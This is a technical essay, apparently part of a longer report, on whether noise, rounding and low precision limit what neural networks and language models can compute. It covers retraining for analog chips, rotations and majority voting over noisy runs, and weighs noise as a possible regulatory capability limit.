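Majority voting relies on a signal having only two possible values, but a neuron's output can take any value, and Gaussian noise makes every copy of it slightly wrong. Averaging N copies reduces the error only by a factor of √N, so a thousandfold reduction takes a million copies.

Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, found a more efficient method that uses a code from the brain. Grid cells, which help mammals keep track of their location, fire when the animal is at regularly spaced places. One group of cells gives the location only up to a multiple of its spacing, much as a clock gives the hour but not the day. Several groups with different spacings together identify a single location. The arithmetic is the same as in the Ozaki II scheme, which identifies a number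 by its remainders.

Such a code can correct errors if the network uses only a few widely separated values, because most combinations of remainders then match no allowed value. A decoder, itself made of noisy neurons, finds the allowed value that best fits the noisy remainders, and the network encodes that value again for the next step. This removes the noise from earlier steps unless it was strong enough to make a different value fit better.

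With this code, Zlokapa and colleagues proved a counterpart to von Neumann's result. They allow Gaussian noise on every neuron's output and let each connection fail with some probability. If the noise and the failure probability are both below fixed thresholds, a network can compute any formula of N gates with a total error probability of at most δ, using a number of neurons proportional to N × log(N/δ). They also simulated a noisy network that multiplies two-bit numbers, and its size grew as the theory predicted.

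The number of groups the code needs grows exponentially with the square of sigma, so strong noise soon requires a very large number of them. Animals seem to have only about ten groups, but each consists of thousands of repeated units. Zlokapa and colleagues calculated that computation with ten groups and 3,000 repetitions would remain reliable up to a sigma of about 1.4 and a connection failure rate of about 0.7. They estimated that both values are about 0.5 for real neurons.

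The result shows that exact computation is possible in principle even with Gaussian noise in every neuron. But the weights were chosen by hand to implement the code, so it does not show that ordinary training would produce anything similar.

### Networks whose whole memory is noisy

Some theorems do set an upper limit on what a noisy network can compute. They concern recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a fixed number of activations from each step to the next as its only memory.

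*Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) summarises the classic results for networks without noise. Recurrent networks are equivalent to finite automata (machines with a fixed number of states) when their weights are whole numbers, and to Turing machines (the standard model of a general-purpose computer) when their weights are fractions. Exact fractions add this power because they let a single activation hold an unlimited string of digits.

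Noise wipes out the later digits. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen proved in the 1990s that even arbitrarily weak noise reduces such a network to a finite automaton. They assume that the network works in discrete steps and that its state is a fixed-length list of numbers within fixed bounds. Noise moves the state at every step, and the probability density of the resulting state is uniformly continuous, at least within each of a finite number of regions. The network must accept every string in a language with probability at least ½ + ρ and every other string with probability at most ½ − ρ, for some fixed ρ above zero.

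Under these assumptions, the network can recognise only regular languages, which are those a finite automaton can recognise. For example, it can check whether a string has an even number of 1s, but not whether all brackets match when they can be nested to any depth. This limit holds even with unlimited running time and exact weights.

If the noise never exceeds a small enough bound, a suitable recurrent network can still recognise any given regular language without error. For Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, Maass and Sontag proved a much stricter limit in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*. They assume that the noise is independent from step to step and affects every unit, with a density that stays above some positive level over a large enough region. They also assume that the network takes a fixed number of steps per symbol and has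 to answer as soon as the string ends. For strings longer than some length r, the network's answer can then depend only on the last r symbols, so it can recognise strings that end with 0 but not strings that begin with 0.

The proof shows that noise gradually erases the effect of earlier input. Because the noise can move the state almost anywhere, each step has some probability c of landing in a state that doesn't depend on the previous one. After r further steps, the first symbol can change the probability of acceptance by at most (1 − c)^r. A network that should accept 90 percent of the time after one first symbol and 10 percent after the other needs a difference of 0.8. With c = 0.01, it can maintain that difference for at most 22 further steps.

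But for weak noise, c is extremely small. Suppose a neuron stores one bit as −1 or +1 and resets its value to the nearer of the two at every step. With a sigma of 0.05, flipping the bit takes noise of at least 20 standard deviations, which has a chance below 10⁻⁸⁸ per step. The theorem still implies that the network will eventually lose the bit, but not within the life of any computer. With a sigma of 0.5, the bit flips in 2.3 percent of steps and is practically random after 100. A limit based on this theorem would therefore take effect quite suddenly as sigma rises, like the limits for gates.

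Networks can learn this kind of storage without anyone designing it. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise inside small recurrent networks, and training then pushed the neurons towards their extreme values. The networks' activations formed separate clusters that resembled the states of a finite automaton.

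Feedforward networks can resist noise more easily. Maass and Sontag showed how to convert any feedforward circuit of on-off neurons into a noisy network with the same number of neurons and any desired reliability, by multiplying all the weights and thresholds by a large factor. Noise with a sigma of 0.5 will often change the result when a neuron's sum is 0.7, but practically never when the sum is 70. Noise of a fixed size is therefore a weak safeguard against anyone who can edit the weights. Scaling up the weights would not help against noise that grows in proportion to the activations.

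Maass and Orponen also found that noise puts an upper limit on the VC dimension of these networks when the inputs are real numbers. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a type of network can sort into two groups in every possible way. Enlarging the network beyond its first hidden layer cannot raise this limit. But Maass and Orponen describe their limits as very large, so we can probably infer little about practical ability from the result.

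### How much precision a transformer needs

Most of the theory on transformers concerns rounding rather than random noise. Theorists ask which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve for inputs of every length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the answers, which depend on how many bits each number has and how many intermediate tokens the model may write before it answers.

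Suppose first that the model has to answer immediately and that it stores each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the input is. It can then solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that fixed-depth circuits of reasonable size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is not in this class. A transformer could try to decide it by averaging over the whole string, but each of 1,000 positions would get a weight of 0.001, which rounds to zero if the smallest positive value is 1/256.

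If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of n, the transformer can compute such averages, and its limit rises to TC⁰, a class that also allows majority gates with any number of inputs. This takes little precision, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

Precise weights may matter less than precise activations. Maass (1997) showed in *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets* that a fixed-depth network with on-off inputs and outputs and weights of unlimited precision can be replaced by a somewhat larger network whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. This is broadly consistent with the scaling law for precision, in which using fewer bits has a similar effect to using fewer weights.

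Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, studied transformers that have fixed precision, use standard attention and look only at earlier tokens. They showed that these transformers can recognise exactly the languages that a simple logic can describe with statements about what occurred somewhere earlier in the text. When they trained transformers on various languages, the models handled longer strings perfectly for languages inside this set and consistently failed to for languages outside it. The limit therefore affects trained models as well as idealised ones, at least on artificial languages.

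Written intermediate steps change the picture, as the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect make clear:

| Bits per number | Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Up to about log n | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| About log n | Up to about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | In proportion to n | Only problems solvable in about n² steps |
| About log n | Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
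| About log n | Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the results for about n tokens and for any power of n, using a simplified kind of attention. The result for unlimited tokens, proved in 2026, holds for the attention that real models use. Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but most theorists believe it is much smaller.

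A regulator could not easily turn these results into a cap. A rule limiting precision would also have to limit how much the model may write, because a model with moderate precision and enough room to write can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. The restrictions for short outputs also apply only to solving a problem at all input lengths, so they don't rule out a particular model with 8-bit numbers that solves the problem perfectly for every input it will ever receive.

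### Tokens as exact memory

The proofs about long written reasoning also show that the extra power comes from using the text as memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. To imitate one, the transformer writes a token for each step that records the symbol written and the direction of the next move. To find the symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get the current position, finds the last step at that position and looks up the symbol written there. The activations therefore only have to support one step at a time.

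This suggests that the theorems about recurrent networks need not apply to a language model with noisy activations. That is an inference, not a published theorem. Kolaitis and Sengupta do not discuss noise, and the work of Maass, Orponen and Sontag is older than language models.

The theorem of Maass and Sontag applies only when noise can disturb all of the network's memory. A language model's software stores each token as a whole number in ordinary memory, which noise in the activations does not affect. The model can therefore reread the first token on every pass to decide whether a text began with 0, however long the text has become. To save time, the software usually keeps some activations from earlier passes, including their noise, but it can always recompute them from the text.

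Maass and Orponen cover networks with an exact digital memory attached, but only if the whole state has a fixed size, which excludes a text that grows as the model writes. Real models have a maximum text length, so strictly speaking they are finite automata, in the same sense that every real computer is.

Choosing a token also removes small errors, as von Neumann's restoring stage does. As long as the right token still scores highest, the software picks it, and the stored token contains none of the noise. Small errors therefore cannot build up from one pass to the next as they would in a recurrent network's activations.

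But the text preserves a wrong token as exactly as a right one, so a long computation still needs a way to correct mistakes. Correction is easier for a language model than for von Neumann's machine, because ordinary software can count the votes without error. Setting e to zero in the voting formula leaves 3p² − 2p³, which is smaller than p whenever p is below ½. The threshold of 1/6 therefore no longer applies, and voting helps as long as each pass gives the right token more than half the time.

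Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and noise gives the model a 1 percent chance of producing a wrong token at each step. Without correction, the model almost never finishes the task without a mistake. If the software runs each step five times and keeps the majority's choice, the error rate per step falls to about 1 in 100,000. The whole task then fails only about 1 percent of the time, for five times the computation.

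Voting of this kind works only against fresh noise, not against static noise or rounding. Noise can still limit what a model achieves within a single pass, because the model can't write anything down until the pass ends and its layers may not contain the redundancy that von Neumann's construction needs. A model that fails at a difficult step might still succeed by writing out several easier ones, though this would take more tokens.

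Models that reason without writing out their steps are more exposed to noise. In the set-up that Jerge and Evans used, the model does not store the result of each round in a token. If such a model fed its activations back for hundreds of rounds, with fresh noise in each, its intermediate results would be vulnerable in much the same way as the memory of a noisy recurrent network, although the exact prompt would still be available.

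## Networks trained to tolerate noise

Von Neumann could design a reliable machine from unreliable parts because he knew how often they would fail. Nobody can set the billions of weights in a language model by hand, but engineers can disturb a network during training so that it learns weights that work despite the disturbance. They usually do this to save electricity or memory, but their results also show how much of the ability that noise seems to destroy returns once a network adapts.

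### How the training works

In each step of ordinary training, a backward pass calculates the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. To train a network under a disturbance, engineers apply the disturbance to a temporary copy of the weights and run the forward pass with that copy. They then use the resulting gradient to update the undisturbed originals, called the master weights.

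Rounding complicates training because it has no useful slope. Suppose a network has one weight, stored as 0.37, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of 0.25. With an input of 2, the output is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, but it should be 1. Moving the stored weight to 0.371 doesn't change the output, because the weight still rounds to 0.25. The slope of the loss is therefore zero, so gradient descent doesn't update the weight.

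The straight-through estimator avoids this by treating rounding as if it had a slope of 1, but only in the backward pass. If the loss is the squared error, its slope with respect to the rounded weight is 2 × (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −2, and the algorithm uses the same slope to update the stored weight. With a step size of 0.01, the stored weight rises by 0.02 to 0.39, which rounds to 0.5, so the output becomes 1.

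Training needs the master weight because small updates to the rounded weight would never add up. Adding 0.02 to a rounded weight of 0.25, for example, would give 0.27, which rounds back to 0.25. The same problem arises on hardware that can set each weight to only a limited number of values. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, deal with it by accumulating small updates before writing them to the device.

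### Flatter and more redundant networks

The curvature formula explains why training under fresh noise helps. A little noise raises the average loss by ½σ² times the sum of the curvatures, so training has to keep both the loss and the curvature low. Suppose training could end at either of two sets of weights. Without noise, the first has a loss of 2.00 and the second 2.10, but the curvatures add up to 200 around the first and only 20 around the second. Ordinary training favors the first. With σ = 0.05, the average losses become 2.25 and 2.125, so training under noise favors the second, although that network is slightly worse when there is no noise.

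Spreading a signal over many weights also helps. Suppose 100 incoming activations all equal 1, and the neuron's sum should be 1. The neuron could have one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0, or 100 weights of 0.01. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 2 percent of the largest weight, the error in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 in the first case and 0.0002 × √100 = 0.002 in the second. Spreading the signal only works if many activations carry the same information, as the wires in von Neumann's bundles do.

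Training with noise does not necessarily produce this redundancy by itself. In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) found that image classifiers trained with bit errors had more extreme weights. Weight clipping, which limits every weight to a fixed maximum size after each training step, spread the signal across more weights. Training rewards confident answers, and a network with only small weights has to combine many of them to be confident.

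To test this explanation, Stutz and colleagues trained a network with clipped weights to reach only 90 percent confidence in the right answer. The network then needed fewer large weights, and its error rate with 1 percent of the bits wrong rose from 13 to 29 percent.

### Random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues wanted to run chips at a lower voltage, which saves energy but causes bit errors in memory. Each training step of their method, RandBET, calculates one gradient with clean weights and one with weights that have random bit flips, then applies both to the master weights. The errors start only after the network has made some progress, because errors from the beginning can stop it from learning at all.

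Their main network sorted pictures into ten classes and had 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each. Flipping 1 percent of the bits changed about 440,000 of them and left an error in roughly one weight in 13. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent.

| Training | No bit errors | 0.5% of bits wrong | 1% wrong | 1.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 88.7 | 68.0 | 31.4 |
| Weight clipping | 95.0 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 91.9 |
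| Weight clipping and bit errors | 95.4 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 |

At the highest error rate, training restored nearly all the lost accuracy, with most of the recovery coming from clipping. This required a full training run of 250 passes through the data, with about twice the usual computation per step. Adding bit errors to the training helped less on a harder task with more image categories.

How the software converted weights to whole numbers could matter as much as the training. With 0.5 percent of the bits wrong, a 4-bit network with clipped weights was 92 percent accurate if the software rounded each weight to the nearest whole number, but only 10 percent accurate, no better than guessing, if it cut off the fraction. Without bit errors, the two versions' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other.

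The tolerance carried over well to real memory chips. On one chip with 2.75 percent of its bits wrong, accuracy was still 92 percent. On another, the errors clustered in columns, unlike the random errors in training. Accuracy on that chip was 93 percent at an error rate of about 1 percent.

Tolerance did not carry over to other errors when training had always used the same ones. One network trained with a fixed pattern of errors in 2.5 percent of its bits had an error rate of 7.9 percent under that pattern. When Stutz and colleagues removed more than half of the bit errors, its error rate rose to 14.1 percent because it had adapted so closely to the full pattern. A similar network with clipped weights got 62 percent of the pictures wrong when 2.5 percent of the bits flipped at random.

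Training with errors in the weights did not help much with errors in the activations either. When 0.5 percent of the activation bits were wrong, it reduced the error rate only from 21.6 to 19.8 percent, while training with activation errors reduced it to 10.2 percent. A network trained with errors in its weights, activations and input images tolerated all of them fairly well, but its error rate without any bit errors was 9.2 percent, about twice the usual figure.

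A later, less demanding method, the bounded weights of Fuengfusin and Tamukoh described earlier, needs no bit errors during training. With 8-bit weights, it raised a classifier's accuracy at one error per 100,000 bits from 48 to 63 percent after five passes through the data. But none of their small classifiers worked at one error per 10,000 bits, a hundredth of the rate that the best networks in the table tolerated, possibly because the bounding functions still let a flipped bit turn a tiny weight into 1, which is very large for a weight.

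### Analog chips

The best evidence about language models comes from analog chips, whose arithmetic is inherently noisy. Such a chip stores each weight as the conductance of an electrical device. A voltage represents the incoming activation, the current through the device represents the product, and the currents on a shared wire add up to the weighted sum. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections that these chips could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's A100, so hardware makers have a strong incentive to make models tolerate the noise.

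The noise on these chips is partly static and partly fresh. The chip never sets a device's conductance exactly, and that error stays until someone reprograms the device. Each read adds fresh noise, and the conductance drifts over time. Converters also round the numbers that enter and leave the analog part.

*Hardware aware training for large scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, an earlier paper from IBM researchers, showed that retraining could restore many kinds of network to their normal accuracy on simulated analog hardware. Large language models were harder, partly because developers rarely release the training data. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by having the original model generate 20 billion tokens of text. They used this text to train a copy under noise to reproduce the original's probabilities for each next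 token, a technique called distillation. The training clipped the weights and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 percent of the largest weight in each group. As in the work on bit errors, clipping helped more than noise, and the combination worked best.

They tested the resulting models with noise based on measurements from an IBM chip. The first score for each model is an average over nine tests, and the second is for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

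| Model and test | Original, no noise | Original, noise | Retrained, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, nine tests | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Phi-3-mini, word problems | 79.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, nine tests | 45.5 | 35.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, word problems | 45.8 | 22.6 | 30.8 |

Retraining recovered about half of the average loss in both models. On the word problems, it recovered 60 percent of Phi's loss and 35 percent of Llama's. The actual benefit is slightly larger, because only the retrained models also had to work with 8-bit inputs and outputs. Retraining also made the effect of the noise more consistent. The standard deviation of Phi's score on the word problems across random draws of the noise fell from 8.1 points to 1.0.

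More of the same training would probably not close the gap. Phi's average under noise was 63.7 after 1 billion tokens, 66.0 after 10 billion and 66.3 after 20 billion, and Llama did no better with 40 billion tokens than with 20 billion. Starting this training earlier may help more. Büchel and colleagues repeated part of the pretraining of RoBERTa, an older language model, under simulated hardware conditions. It averaged 85.2 on a set of language tasks with noise, compared with 83.3 when only the final fine-tuning had used those conditions. The original model averaged 86.0 without noise.

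Tolerance to random noise carried over to other disturbances. The retrained Phi did better than the models it was compared with under noise modelled on another type of device and at twice the normal noise strength. When Büchel and colleagues simply rounded its weights to 4 bits, it averaged 66.6, slightly more than a version trained specifically for 4-bit rounding.

Preparing a model for rounding gave much less protection against noise. Hardware noise lowered the retrained Phi's average by 2.2 points and lowered the average of the version trained for rounding by 5.1. The worst result came from SpinQuant, which adjusts a finished model for 4-bit rounding. With the most accurate version of SpinQuant, Phi's average fell from 67.6 to 43.7 under noise, while the original model scored 62.0 under the same noise. Büchel and colleagues think that training with rounding adapts a model too closely to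 one fixed set of errors, and the fixed-pattern experiment with bit errors is consistent with this explanation.

Karfakis and Gupta recover much of the lost accuracy without training any weights. Their method uses rotations, which mix numbers together in a way that software can exactly undo. For example, one rotation turns the list 4, 0, 0, 0 into 2, 2, 2, 2, which halves the largest value but keeps the sum of the squares at 16. On these chips, the largest weight sets the scale of the errors for all its neighbours, so spreading out the large values makes every error smaller. The chip stores the rotated weights, and ordinary digital circuits rotate the results back, which adds less than 1 percent to the number of operations.

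On one simulated chip, Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model, scored 74.4 percent on four tests at full precision and 27.0 percent with the chip's errors, which is close to guessing. Rotation and a few related adjustments raised the score to 72.2 percent, recovering about 95 percent of the loss. In IBM's set-up, the same method raised Phi-3-mini from 72.9 to 78.4 percent on a similar set of tests, compared with 79.7 percent for the retrained model of Büchel and colleagues. It raised Llama-3.2-1B from 36.4 to 42.8 percent, compared with 45.5 percent for the retrained model.

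The rotations work because the errors depend on the largest weight. They would not help against Gaussian noise of a fixed size in every weight, since rotating such noise gives noise of the same size. But an operator who can edit the weights can instead counter fixed-size noise by making the weights larger, as Maass and Sontag did in their proofs.

### Training at low precision

Quantization-aware training rounds the weights in every forward pass and updates them with the straight-through estimator. Its advantage depends on how well the alternatives work. Büchel and colleagues quantized Llama-3.2-1B to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations with a fixed activation scale. SpinQuant alone lowered the model's average score from 45.5 to 25.3, while quantization-aware training kept it at 40.2. But SpinQuant scored 42.4 when the activation scale was recomputed for every token, so accuracy could also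 be recovered without training. Phi needed little training, averaging 65.3 after 1 billion tokens and 65.6 after 20 billion.

Training makes a much bigger difference below 2 bits. Qwen3 models that were already trained scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests when researchers rounded their weights to 2 bits. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 models instead used weights of only −1, 0 or 1 (log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits each) in the forward pass throughout training. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that, from about 3 billion weights upwards, these models matched 16-bit models of the same size trained on the same amount of data. This method requires a complete pretraining run, which used 4 trillion tokens for a 2-billion-weight version released in 2025.

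Other disturbances can still affect models with three-valued weights. *XBTorch* (2026) describes tests of two models from another such family, TriLM, on simulated analog hardware. Their scores depended on the precision of the chip's converters, though the larger model was more robust on every task.

Developers can also use 4-bit arithmetic for most of training, including the backward pass. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports on a model with 12 billion weights trained this way on 10 trillion tokens. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, and its benchmark scores were mostly about the same. Switching to 16 bits for the last phase of training, when the learning rate falls, reduced the remaining gap.

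*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit training on 1 trillion tokens. The best 4-bit recipe raised the final training loss by less than 1.2 percent for a model with 8 billion weights, and by less than 0.81 percent for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

Part of the improvement over earlier recipes came from better rounding of gradients. Rounding 0.3 to the nearest whole number always gives 0, and over a long training run such errors add up in one direction. Randomly rounding it up 30 percent of the time and down 70 percent gives the right average, so deliberate randomness makes this low-precision training more accurate. Agrusa and colleagues replaced this method with one that uses random rotations and makes smaller errors.

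Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15 percent of the layers in both models in 16 bits. When they used 4 bits in every layer, training of the 8-billion-weight model broke down after about 300 billion tokens, and the mixture-of-experts model fell steadily further behind its 16-bit version. A rule that allowed only 4-bit arithmetic might therefore limit training more than the small gaps suggest, unless developers emulated higher precision in software. Short experiments would not show this, because the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

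The training recipe also matters a great deal. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten ways of training an 8-billion-weight Llama model in 4 bits on 160 billion tokens. The final loss was between 0.87 and 6.5 percent higher than with 16 bits, and for one format, adding a rotation reduced the excess from 6.5 to 2.1 percent. The best run without any 16-bit blocks ended about 0.032 above the 16-bit loss, compared with the permanent excess of 0.023 in Kim and colleagues' formula.

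### Unfamiliar noise and lost capacity

Phi-4's original weights contained nearly all the information the model needed to answer the questions under the simulated chip's noise, and rotating them, which only rewrites them in another form, was enough to show this. If a regulator had tested the model on that chip before the rotation, it would have seemed almost useless, and the regulator might have approved the noise as a strong limit.

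A limit based on tests of an unprepared model therefore reflects two effects. Noise removes some ability that no preparation of that model would restore, and it also makes the model perform badly because the weights were never suited to noise. When Phi-3-mini lost 21 points on word problems, at least 13 of them came from the second effect, since retraining recovered them. A better method might recover some of the other 8 or 9. To estimate the loss that preparation can't restore, testers would have to train the model under that noise first, and even then they would learn only what one training method can achieve.

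Developers may make their models tolerate noise without meaning to defeat a limit. Training a model for analog chips makes it less sensitive to both random noise and rounding, and weight clipping helps even when training includes no noise. Two models that score the same under normal conditions could therefore respond very differently to the same noise setting.

Static disturbances are the easiest to adapt to, because training only has to compensate for one draw of the noise. With fresh noise, it has to find weights that tolerate almost any draw. The network trained on a fixed pattern of bit errors did well under that pattern and badly elsewhere, but someone trying to restore one damaged model does not need it to work elsewhere.

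### Access, cost and incomplete recovery

Retraining requires access to the weights, so a noise limit that a developer applies on its own servers is safe from these methods as long as the developer cooperates and customers can only send prompts. Someone who steals clean weights doesn't need to retrain them, because ordinary hardware will run them without noise. Noise training matters most to operators who have to use noisy hardware and to people whose only copy of the model has static noise in its weights.

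Someone who has only the damaged copy of a model is in a weaker position than these researchers were. Büchel and colleagues always had the undamaged model, which they used to generate training text and to supply the probabilities for the noisy model to copy. Public web text also gave decent results, but only when the undamaged model supplied the probabilities. Karfakis and Gupta started from undamaged weights, and a rotation cannot remove noise that is already in the weights. Without the original model, someone would have to train the damaged copy on ordinary text or on another capable model's answers, and these experiments don't show how well that would work.

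Computation is a smaller obstacle. Retraining Phi-3-mini took about 230 hours on 96 older V100 GPUs, or 22,000 GPU-hours. By the researchers' comparison, that equals about 3,700 GPU-hours on A100s, which would cost roughly $7,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per hour, plus the cost of generating the text. Larger models would cost more, and simulating the noise made the main computation about three times slower. Still, the retraining used only 20 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the number used in the original pretraining.

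Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, can further reduce the training needed to make a network tolerate noise. Li and colleagues trained only the adapters for two Llama models, leaving the original weights unchanged on simulated analog hardware. This improved the models' predictions on new text under several kinds of noise. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports large gains in reasoning for a noisy Llama 3.1 8B, although the model remained clearly worse than its digital version.

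Recovery is also incomplete where the disturbance is strong or the model is small. After retraining, Llama-3.2-1B still scored 15 points lower on word problems than it had without noise, a loss of about a third of its original score. With rotations, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 came within 4 points of their normal scores in most tested settings, while Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B remained further from theirs. If this pattern continues in larger models, noise of a given strength will do the least lasting damage to the models that regulators would most want to limit.

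## Repetition, selection and voting among noisy runs

The methods in the previous section adapt a network's weights to noise. A user who can only send prompts can't change the weights, but can send the same prompt many times and compare the answers. If each run gets new noise, the mistakes differ from run to run, and the right answer may still be the most common one.

### How votes add up

Suppose a noisy model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time, down from a higher accuracy without noise, when guessing would give 50 percent. A user asks a question 101 times and keeps the majority answer. On average 60.6 of the answers are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer answers are right, which is about two standard deviations below average. This happens about 2 percent of the time, so the vote is right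 about 98 percent of the time.

| Right on a single run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 55% | 57% | 63% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 80% | 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

Voting makes the result worse if a single run is right less than 50 percent of the time. If a run is right slightly more often than that, voting helps but takes many runs, because the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin above 50 percent. Reaching 98 percent accuracy takes about 100 votes for a model that is right 60 percent of the time, 400 at 55 percent and 10,000 at 51 percent.

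When a question has many possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than any single wrong one to win a vote across many runs. If a model solves an arithmetic problem on 30 percent of runs and no wrong number comes up on more than 10 percent, the right answer will win. A user who can check answers needs only one correct run. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300.

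Voting is especially effective on long tasks, where errors compound. With a 1 percent error rate per step, a model completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. If the software runs each step three times and keeps the majority answer, a step fails only when at least two runs go wrong, which happens about 0.03 percent of the time. The chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 97 percent, using three times the computation.

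### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

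Their system, MAKER, made separate requests for every move. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, returned the next move and the resulting position. The software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

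1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model made roughly one error per 1,000 moves. At that rate, requiring each chosen move to lead by two votes would give only about a 35 percent chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, while requiring a lead of three would give a 99.9 percent chance. With a lead of three, MAKER got every move right.

The model made these errors without any injected noise, but the same formula applies to errors caused by fresh noise. The table uses this formula and a companion formula for cost to show what higher error rates would require for a 95 percent chance of completing the same number of steps.

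| Errors per step | Lead needed | Average answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 42 | 210 |
| 49% | 421 | 21,000 |

Noise that raised the error rate from 0.1 percent to 40 percent would make the task take about 70 times as much computation, but the task would still be possible. Making the task longer adds little to the computation needed per step. At a 10 percent error rate, if the task had a thousand times as many steps, the winning answer at each step would need a lead of 11 votes instead of 8.

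The method requires splitting the task into small steps. If each request covers many steps, one error spoils the whole answer, and the total cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per request. At a 10 percent error rate, asking for 10 moves at a time would roughly double the cost, and asking for 100 would multiply it by about 25,000. The Towers of Hanoi splits perfectly into small steps, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so they tested a model's ability to carry out a plan but not to find one. In open-ended work such as research, people may not know the steps in advance, and it may be hard to check automatically whether two differently worded answers agree.

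The errors also have to be mostly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, it got no move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, a few positions still led to repeated errors, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced these repeated errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since overlong answers were more often wrong. Software could discard noisy runs that end in gibberish in the same way, so noise that garbles the text might be easier to overcome than noise that produces plausible mistakes.

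### Errors that every run shares

An average score doesn't show whether runs make the same errors. Suppose a noisy model is right 70 percent of the time on four fifths of the yes-or-no questions in a test and 20 percent of the time on the rest. Its average is 60 percent, as in the first example. With 101 votes per question, it gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so its score levels off at 80 percent instead of 98.

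Static noise is the extreme case. Without sampling, where the software sometimes picks a less likely token, all 101 answers are identical and the score stays at 60 percent. With sampling, voting gives the right answer to questions where the damaged network still favours it, and a wrong answer to the others. The same is true of rounding.

This protection depends on everyone having the same damaged copy. If a developer drew the static noise separately for each customer, the copies' errors would again be largely independent, and several customers could pool their answers.

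### Choosing among thousands of noisy copies

Someone who has the weights can also try many draws of noise and keep the best ones. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 copies of a model and added different Gaussian noise to each copy's weights, with a sigma of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003. They scored every copy on 200 practice questions and had the best 50 vote on the test questions.

The results were often as good as those of standard reinforcement learning with the same training computation. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 10.8 to 63.6 percent and OLMo-3-7B's from 64.8 to 85.0 percent. Running 50 copies takes 50 times as much computation per answer, but Gan and Isola found that a single model trained on the copies' answers could keep most of the gain. On grade-school word problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.8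 percent originally, 76.4 percent with 50 voting copies, and 74.9 percent after this training.

They concluded that a large trained network is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, which are nearby sets of weights that are better at one task and often worse at others. These specialists seemed to be more common around larger models. Practically none of the noisy copies of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion weights, matched or beat the original on word problems, compared with 64 percent for the largest, with 32 billion.

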